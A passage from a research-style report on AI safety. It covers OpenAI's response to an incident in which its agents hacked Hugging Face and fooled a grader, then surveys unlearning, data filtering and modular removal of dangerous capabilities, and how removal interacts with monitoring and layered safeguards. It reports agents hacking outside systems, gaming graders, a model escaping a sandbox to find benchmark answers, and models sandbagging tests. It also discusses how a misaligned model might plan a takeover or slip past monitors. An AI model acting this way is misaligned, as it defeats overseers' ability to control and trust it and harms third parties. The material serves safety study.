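OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had locked away the internal model's weights and stopped all work on the model. It then introduced the stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring and two-week training pause described earlier. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

The attack and Astra's hacking ability were both reasons for these changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made the work more urgent. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

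OpenAI also changed how it trains models. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. These measures address the causes of the incident well, particularly because so much of the activity came from tasks no model had solved. But the agents in July put most of their effort into fooling a grader, and future models could learn to fool these graders too.

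The company is also setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a run. Those rules may matter as much as better detection, given what happened after the alert in June.

Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. The complaint about missing reasoning is fair, although OpenAI's shorter summary does quote the agents. The complaint that OpenAI treats the problem as prosaic applies better to its early statements than to its later ones. In September, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the attack mainly as a security issue, and now attributed it to models using misaligned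 strategies on hard tasks. The attack was still the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI had found.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Monitoring this broad would have covered the ExploitGym runs. Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's test based on the incident, but OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

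OpenAI's plan does not remove hacking skill from its models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme for vetted security users so that the company could use that skill to defend itself.

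## How far unlearning, data filtering and detachable modules remove a capability

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used hacking skills they had learned in training. To remove such a skill, a developer can edit the finished model, leave the relevant text out of its training data, or train the model so that the skill is concentrated in a part of the network that can later be deleted. Researchers have tried all three approaches, mostly on small models. Their results need careful interpretation because a model can behave the same way whether knowledge has been hidden or removed.

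### A test for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can often show whether an unlearning method removed facts from a model's weights or only hid them. They take facts that the method should have removed, split them at random into two groups, retrain the model on one group, and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that learning one gives no clue to another. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If the model can now answer questions about the facts left out of the retraining, the answers must still have been in its weights.

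The test approximates a stricter definition. Suppose the World Health Organization could have been founded in either 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if someone who studied the model's weights could do no better than chance at picking the right year. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero, written I(U(θ); Y) = 0. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, but a high score after retraining shows that the condition fails.

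Suppose a model knows the birth years of 100 invented people, and a developer tries to make it forget them. After unlearning, the model scores 27% on questions with four options, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A tester then retrains it on 80 of the birth years and asks about the other 20. If the information were gone, the model should get about 5 right, but it gets 17. The original model, retrained on the same 80 facts, gets 18. Dividing 17 by 18 gives a recovery rate of 94%, so the unlearning hid nearly all of the information instead of removing it. A model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of about 28%, because it would guess about 5 answers correctly.

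Deeb and Roger did this mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used dates of historical events, questions from general exams, facts related to biological and cyber threats, and invented birthdays. For each of these sets, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while training it normally on other text, and another trains it on wrong answers. The third, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), disrupts the model's internal activity when the unwanted subject comes up.

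The recovery rate was above 88% for every method as long as the unlearning left the model's other knowledge largely intact. On the historical dates, much of the information came back even when RMU was strong enough to severely damage the model's other knowledge. The retraining didn't teach the answers, since a model that had never seen the invented birthdays scored at most 31% after the same retraining.

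### Why this matters when the model is the threat

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing the knowledge completely. If the threat is a person typing requests, hiding the knowledge so well that no prompt brings it out could be enough, although that is hard to verify.

Hiding knowledge without removing it is a weaker protection against a misaligned model. Unlearning suppresses knowledge in the kinds of text that the developer used for unlearning, such as exam questions about software exploits. As with refusal training, this suppression may not carry over to an agent in the middle of a long task. Developers can't check every situation an agent might face, but they can check whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Retraining the model is useful for this check even if it is behind a secure API and outsiders can never retrain it.

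A misaligned model might also fail a test on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to. An ordinary test of the model's answers can't show whether it failed deliberately or lacked the knowledge.

A model has more difficulty hiding knowledge from retraining, because retraining doesn't depend on its cooperation. Each training step changes the weights to make the correct answer more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have said. If the model in the example had been answering wrongly on purpose, the simplest change that corrects its answers about 80 birthdays would probably stop it withholding birthdays in general, and it would then answer correctly about the other 20 as well. If it had really forgotten them all, training on the 80 would not restore the other 20.

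This protection isn't complete, because a model might withhold each fact separately, so that retraining on some of them wouldn't affect the rest. Deeb and Roger didn't study deliberate failure, but they trained a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. It got 32% of the hidden birthdays right before retraining and 92% afterwards. This result is encouraging, though a capable model trying to deceive its testers might hide things better. Deeb and Roger also expect that the test could fail if each hidden fact were stored in a different part of the network.

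A more serious limitation is that the test works for facts but not for skills. Someone who practises a few programming exercises gets better at others, so it is hard to divide programming into independent pieces. Retraining a model on hacking exercises would both reveal what it already knew and teach it to hack. To test for a hidden skill, researchers would ideally compare how quickly the model learns it with how quickly a second model that never had the skill learns it. That means training another model from scratch, which is expensive for large models.

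### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with models of just 100 million weights. In one experiment they tried to remove Korean from a model trained on English and Korean. In another they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They also trained "clean" models on data without the unwanted material.

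The researchers first trained the original model to imitate the clean model until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, which is the best result unlearning could achieve if judged by behaviour alone. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the clean model. It had kept a lot of what it needed to learn the language, even though nothing in its behaviour showed this.

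By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained a network with random weights to imitate the same clean model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. Developers don't normally have a clean model to imitate, so the researchers then distilled a model that had been through ordinary unlearning, which means they trained a new network on its outputs. The new network copies the unlearned model's behavior but mostly doesn't acquire the capabilities still hidden in that model's weights. The distilled models were much slower to relearn the unwanted material, though the method worked less well when the original unlearning had been poor.

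Distilling into an entirely new network takes a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. It changes each weight according to the formula

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0.6, for example, 40% of the old weight remains. More damage makes the unwanted capability harder to recover, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

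The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge measured by WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a stand-in for knowledge of weapons. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think this is because they could distil on only 0.015% as much text as the model had originally learned from. A large company could distil on much more text.

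AI companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so adding an unlearning step before distillation might cost them little. However, the original large model would still have the dangerous capability. If the company kept using that model for internal research, its most capable agents would be the ones that hadn't gone through unlearning.

Later training is also a problem for newer unlearning methods. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to a small model and then trained it on facts about invented authors. After RMU, the model's score for reproducing these facts rose from 0.03 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had never known the facts, so this shows how easily it could learn new ones but doesn't test for hidden knowledge. Li and colleagues propose adjusting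 the parts of the network that would learn a forbidden subject so that training barely changes them. This could help with published weights, but it matters less for an API model if the developer controls all the training.

### Leaving documents out of training

In principle, data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest detailed public experiment. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons.

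The researchers first had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The stricter filter removed every such document, about 8% of the main training set. With the milder filter, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last stage of training, and the researchers kept those it cleared. This roughly halved the share removed at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

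The filtered models scored about as well as chance on WMDP biology questions when they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject. The models still resisted relearning it, while earlier safeguards added to finished models had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This attack was in one way harsher than Deeb and Roger's test, because the text could teach the models relevant biology as well as uncover what they already knew. Their slow recovery is therefore good evidence that they had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

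In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not very much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would mainly struggle to find good material, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. That difficulty matters when the weights are published. The evidence that the knowledge is missing is more useful for a secured API model, and they suggest that filtering could be useful for such models too.

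They also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful subjects, but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that offers its model through an API may be more exposed to this problem than to a deliberate attack, because it often continues to train its models on new tasks. If the company has only hidden a capability, this training could restore it by accident.

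These results have several limitations. The models had no training as chatbots or agents, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it got half the WMDP biology questions right. Multiple-choice tests can also be misleading. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, filtering was less effective than circuit breaking. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

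The researchers tried to go further by adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Filtering may also remove knowledge but not unwanted behaviour. In other studies, researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with a pathogen, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering could limit the damage a reckless agent is able to do without making it behave more carefully.

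### Anthropic's filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt at Anthropic to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every training document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data, using the same number of examples for each. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized.

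The unfiltered model got 33.7% of the WMDP questions right and the filtered model got 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25%. The calculation is:

- Without filtering, the model scored 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- With filtering, it scored 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
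- The filtered model therefore kept 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67% of the advantage over guessing, and lost 33%.

Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, but it makes the percentage sensitive to small errors. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The unfiltered model was also not far above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. The result shows that Anthropic's filter worked to some extent, but not how much knowledge a similar filter would remove from a model that knew the subject well.

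General knowledge, programming and ordinary science showed no significant decline. The researchers didn't test whether later training would restore the lost knowledge.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on a set of artificial examples. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues had it double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The filter probably failed because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer can't judge a filter just by its accuracy on artificial examples, and may have to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

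Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering could also help with misalignment, for example by removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. They think this might make a model both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it, but their experiment doesn't test either idea. The idea that filtering could make a model less inclined to misbehave is also in some tension with the suggestion that filtering works for knowledge but not for behaviour.

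### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text when only a few sentences are dangerous, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small can't do anything truly dangerous.

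A classifier marked the tokens related to medicine. In one version, the researchers left these tokens in the model's input but didn't train it to predict them. In a stricter version, they also replaced the tokens in the input with a placeholder.

With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Rathi and Radford call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got bigger.

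Prediction error somewhat overstates the method's effect, since the method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. But the filtered models also did badly on other medical tests. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When writing their own answers to common health questions, they were right about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects.

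Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training it would take to teach the models medicine later, which the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure. They trained each model on medical papers until it caught up with the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with the stricter token filter needed about 13 times as much text as a model that had been through RMU, while a model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering with their larger models. Medical words turn up in many kinds of documents, which may make medicine harder to filter than the biology of dangerous viruses. The two studies also measured recovery differently.

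Rathi and Radford found that a model ignorant of a subject can still learn when to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary ones and refused a lot of harmless requests. Token filtering and refusal training therefore seem to work well together.

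### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Any filter will miss some documents. Large models can learn a lot from a few examples, so even a few missed documents could teach them something dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by leaving the unwanted material in the training data but controlling where the model stores what it learns.

Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Normally, each piece of training text can change every weight in the network. When the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, the method cancels the changes outside the reserved part. When the text is clearly about something else, the method switches the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text that the classifier can't label confidently can change the whole network.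 At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This can work even when the classifier misses some of the unwanted text. The reserved part is already good at the subject, so it tends to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled text too. In tests with children's stories in English and Spanish, the method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

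Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. For a given level of general knowledge, their method, selective gradient masking, removed more biology than filtering did. They also measured how much training on biology each resulting model needed to catch up with a normal one. The model made with selective gradient masking needed 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model that had been through RMU. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million. The main advantage of selective gradient masking is therefore that it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects, though it needs about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

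These results are promising, but a model with 254 million weights is tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues also measured knowledge by how well the model predicted text, which is very different from testing whether it can carry out a task.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a related method called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete this module or keep it for customers who need it.

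The researchers made four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each can be on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions of the model. Anthropic calls ordinary data filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version would need its own training run.

Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on the subject, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the more difference it made whether the module was there. Restoring deleted knowledge with a small amount of training was about as hard as restoring knowledge the researchers had filtered out of the training data. But these tests also measured only how well the model predicted text. A model that is worse at predicting articles about cybersecurity might still program well enough to break into a server. Anthropic acknowledges that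 some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. It hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it will.

GRAM's flexibility is more useful against human misuse than against a misaligned model. A hospital laboratory that has passed Anthropic's checks could get the version with the virology module, and an anonymous customer could get the version without it. But an agent working for the laboratory would still have the full capability, so GRAM helps against misaligned models only by keeping that capability from most other agents.

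### Large models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones companies now sell, and none of it measures whether a model can carry out a dangerous task.

| Method | Largest model tested | What the model was meant to lose | How researchers measured the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone (Deeb and Roger) | 8 billion weights | Dates, exam subjects, threat-related facts, invented birthdays | Multiple-choice questions |
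| Unlearning and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | About 2 billion | Korean, multiplication and division, weapons-related knowledge | Text prediction, arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions |
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | Multiple-choice questions, with and without the options visible |
| Document filtering (Chen and colleagues) | "Medium" | Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | Multiple-choice questions |
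| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Text prediction, multiple-choice questions, written answers |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology, Spanish | Text prediction |
| GRAM (Anthropic) | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a programming language | Text prediction |

Several of these methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging. But larger models are also better at learning from the few documents a filter misses, and the experiments used models far too small to show which effect is stronger. Most large AI companies do some filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at what these companies had said about it in 2025, none had explained exactly what it removed or how it tested the result.

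The Chinese company Moonshot has since published figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model has nearly 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the model's training text and its reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep its general programming skill.

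Moonshot tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. A similar version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. This is a better kind of test than multiple-choice questions, because the model has to do the hacking. The other scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

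| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that a lot of hacking is ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and trying again. The released model was very good at this, scoring 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material. Moonshot's scores don't distinguish between these explanations or show how quickly further training would restore what the model lost.

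Baptista reports that Moonshot did not want a model with published weights to push hacking ability beyond what existing models could already do. It never aimed to remove hacking skill completely. It succeeded by its own test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. The goal is sensible for limiting human misuse, for the same reason that Google considers rival models when it assesses misuse.

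The cuts do much less to reduce the risk from a misaligned model. Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, yet Constantin reports that in August it escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Even after the cuts, its successor could solve more than twice as many of the tasks as K3.

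## Whether removal adds safety when a model's other safeguards work

Moonshot removed only a little of Kimi's hacking skill, but better methods may come. A developer with a better method would still have to decide whether to use it on an API model that already has refusal training, classifiers and monitoring.

### Roger's argument for removal

Fabien Roger, who designed the retraining test for hidden knowledge with Aghyad Deeb, also wrote an essay on why removal would be worth having. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that it would make a takeover harder for a badly misaligned AI even if the AI tried. In numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

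1. Some harmful plans depend on specific information, such as facts about viruses or known types of software flaw.
2. A misaligned model can't use information that is missing from its weights, unless it looks the information up or works it out again.
3. Retraining can show whether the information is still in the weights, even if the model would otherwise hide it.
4. Developers have no equally direct test of whether a model's intentions are good.
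5. Removal therefore gives developers a protection they can check without having to trust the model.

Roger's essay compares removal only with other ways of limiting the knowledge a model can use, which Roger considers harder to evaluate. It doesn't explicitly compare removal with good intentions, but that comparison is needed to show that removal offers something alignment training doesn't. The UK tests support the view that good intentions are also harder to evaluate than removal, since Anthropic's newer models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the tests.

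One of Roger's examples is a model trying to hack its way out of a data centre when 90% of the vulnerabilities it knows about are fake. It can't tell which are real, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught. A model planning a takeover would similarly be worse off if it had never read about how to do it, or didn't know what countermeasures people had prepared. It might not know which of its thoughts people could read.

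Roger thinks a model would find it very hard to rediscover some information, such as virology and most facts about its own situation, including who runs the company that built it. Removing this information should help even if the model can reason without writing anything down. Given enough time, a model could probably work out other things, such as common types of software flaw or ways to persuade people. Roger expects removing these to help if the developer also does at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Models that work on cybersecurity would keep the knowledge they need.

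Readers of the essay questioned whether the retraining test is too strict. If a developer removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be distinctive enough that a little retraining would let the model work out what was missing. The model would then fail the test even though the knowledge had been removed. The reply in the discussion is that a misaligned model might notice the same gap and fill it in for itself, so the model should fail the test.

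The test could also be too lenient. A model might recall a dangerous fact only when the prompt contains a certain password. Retraining would normally expose this hidden knowledge, but if somebody found a way to make models resist retraining, a model could pass the test and still have the knowledge. Developers who want to rely on the test therefore shouldn't use unlearning methods that work mainly by making a model hard to retrain.

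### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue more generally against relying on a model's good behaviour. Alignment aims to make a model follow human intentions and values, and what these require often depends on context. An explanation that is fine in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. They define capability control as setting hard limits that apply in every context. For example, these limits would never allow a model to give detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whoever asked and whatever the reason.

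They consider the objection that a fully aligned model wouldn't need hard limits because it would never use a harmful capability. They answer that people can exploit context by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. That answer concerns human misuse, but a misaligned model can also misread the context without anybody's help. If Claude Mythos 5 had been unable to write malicious code, it couldn't have used such code to attack the software project in the UK test, whatever it believed about the maintainer.

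This is a good argument for hard limits, but removal is only one kind of hard limit. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining controls on the training data, the weights and the finished system, and think data controls matter most when a developer publishes the weights. For agents, they treat system controls as a primary line of defence, partly because some can give guarantees that don't depend on what the model has learned. For instance, software can label everything an agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and block access to a bank account whenever untrusted material could have influenced the request. The labels have to be right, which is difficult in practice. Still, for a model behind an API, the position paper supports restricting an agent's actions at least as much as it supports removing knowledge.

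### The redundancy objection

Suppose a perfect filter leaves a model's weights with no knowledge of a dangerous subject, so that retraining uncovers none, and the model is just as good at everything else. An agent built on this model could still search the web for the missing facts and use them in the same task, or work out some of them by reasoning.

To stop a model from looking up knowledge that was filtered out, the developer has to train it not to, or monitor it and step in. But a model that reliably avoids looking up an attack would presumably also avoid carrying out an attack it already knew. A monitor that reliably catches the search should catch the attack too. So the developer doesn't need the filter if alignment or monitoring works, and if neither works, the filter won't stop the model for long.

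This objection is serious, particularly for agents with open access to the web and for subjects well covered there. It is less convincing when safeguards sometimes fail. A monitor that stops most attacks still lets a few through, and some of those might fail if the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

Looking something up also leaves a trace. An agent that has to find a way to exploit a flaw, read about it and experiment gives a monitor several more chances to notice than one that already knows the method and may need only one command. This matters most for knowledge of how to get around the monitor, since the model would have to search for it while the monitor was still working. The benefit is smaller when searching is part of the job. For example, an agent asked to review papers on viruses can read one more without looking suspicious.

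### When several safeguards are better than one

The usual reply to the redundancy objection is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

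Dung and Mai examined whether seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, might defeat seven ways of aligning a model. The cheapest methods, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalised from its alignment training in a dangerous way. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it suggests that more alignment training of the same kind may not help much.

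Dung and Mai's analysis doesn't include removal or monitoring. Removing dangerous knowledge should still work against a model that only pretends to be aligned, because pretending doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. But a sudden jump in ability could defeat removal, since a much more capable model might work out the missing knowledge itself. Dung and Mai also count a safeguard's high cost as a weakness, because it tempts companies to skip the safeguard. Removal can have this weakness too, since it can take away useful skills.

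Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the failures of safeguards for agents overlap. Yang used 1,119 examples of agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block, to test a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text and four language models that read the action and judge it. The table compares two pairs of these safeguards that appear almost equally good.

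| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if failures were independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang turns these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P) ÷ ln(g)

Here P is the share of actions that every safeguard missed, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent safeguard would have. For the rules and the judge, the ratio is about 2, as it would be if the two were independent.

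A safeguard's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Yang added rules to the set, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

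This is some reason to think that even weak removal could be useful if it fails in different cases from the monitors. But Yang didn't test removal, and the examples didn't come from an agent adapting to the safeguards. An agent that knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them. Even without an adversary, the rules missed about half the harmful actions in a set from an area they weren't designed for.

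### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the safeguards interact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that users will attempt serious harm with a model while it is in service, and a 1% chance that the model will attempt it on its own. Safeguards stop 99% of the users' attempts, and monitoring stops 90% of the model's. The example starts by assuming that every attempt that gets past these safeguards succeeds.

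The risk from users is 10% × 1% = 0.1%, and the risk from the model is 1% × 10% = 0.1%. The total is 0.2%, or 1 in 500, ignoring the tiny chance that both happen. The developer could then do one of three things:

- **Improve the safeguards against users to 99.9%:** 0.01% + 0.1% = 0.11%.
- **Remove enough capability to halve the success of attempts that nobody stops:** 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.1%.
- **Do both:** 0.005% + 0.05% = 0.055%.

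Better safeguards against users can't bring the total risk below 0.1%, because they don't affect the risk from the model. Removal only halves the risks, but it does slightly better here because it applies to both.

The result depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody knows how to estimate well. This table keeps everything else the same:

| Chance that the model attempts serious harm | Original risk | Better user safeguards | Removal | Both |
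|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.101% | 0.011% | 0.0505% | 0.0055% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0.055% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% | 0.1% | 0.055% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.01% | 0.55% | 0.505% |

Removal halves the risk in every row, but halving a very small risk may not be worthwhile. If the developer has improved the safeguards against users, removal prevents a disaster in about 1 in 18,000 cases when the model has a 0.01% chance of attempting harm, and in about 1 in 200 when the chance is 10%. With these numbers, removal reduces the risk more than better user safeguards do only when the model's chance of attempting harm is above 0.8%.

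Better monitoring would have much the same effect as a better-behaved model. If monitoring stopped 99% of the model's attempts and user safeguards stopped 99.9% of users' attempts, the risk would be 0.02% without removal. Removal would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points, so the redundancy objection would be largely right in that case.

The assumption that removal halves success is also generous. Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's success on hacking tasks by about a tenth, which would reduce the original 0.2% only to about 0.18%. A developer might also be able to halve the model's success rate in another way, such as by cutting off network access that its agents don't need.

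#### Overlapping failures and repeated attempts

The calculation assumes that monitoring misses 10% of the model's attempts, that removal would defeat half of all attempts, and that the two fail independently, so 5% of attempts succeed. But the attempts that get past the monitor may come from models clever enough to manage without the missing knowledge. The success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every attempt the monitor misses needs that knowledge, to 10%, if none does, in which case removal adds nothing against the model.

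A model might also try more than once. If it makes ten attempts and monitoring stops each one with 90% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. If removal independently halves each attempt's chance of success, the overall chance falls to about 40%, a reduction of less than half. However, missing knowledge doesn't affect each attempt independently. If a plan depends on something the model doesn't know, the tenth attempt should fail for the same reason as the first, unless the model has learned something in between. Monitoring can also do better than these figures suggest if staff shut the model down the first time they catch it, though OpenAI's staff didn't do this before the Hugging Face attack.

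### If monitoring gets worse

The 90% is unlikely to stay fixed as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports the results of UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. The researchers tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also state that alignment is not solved, so developers can't count on better-behaved models to make up for weaker monitoring.

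UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AI reviewers as the usual kind of monitor. A developer could add more of them at some extra cost, but Yang's results suggest that a second reviewer may catch much less than expected.

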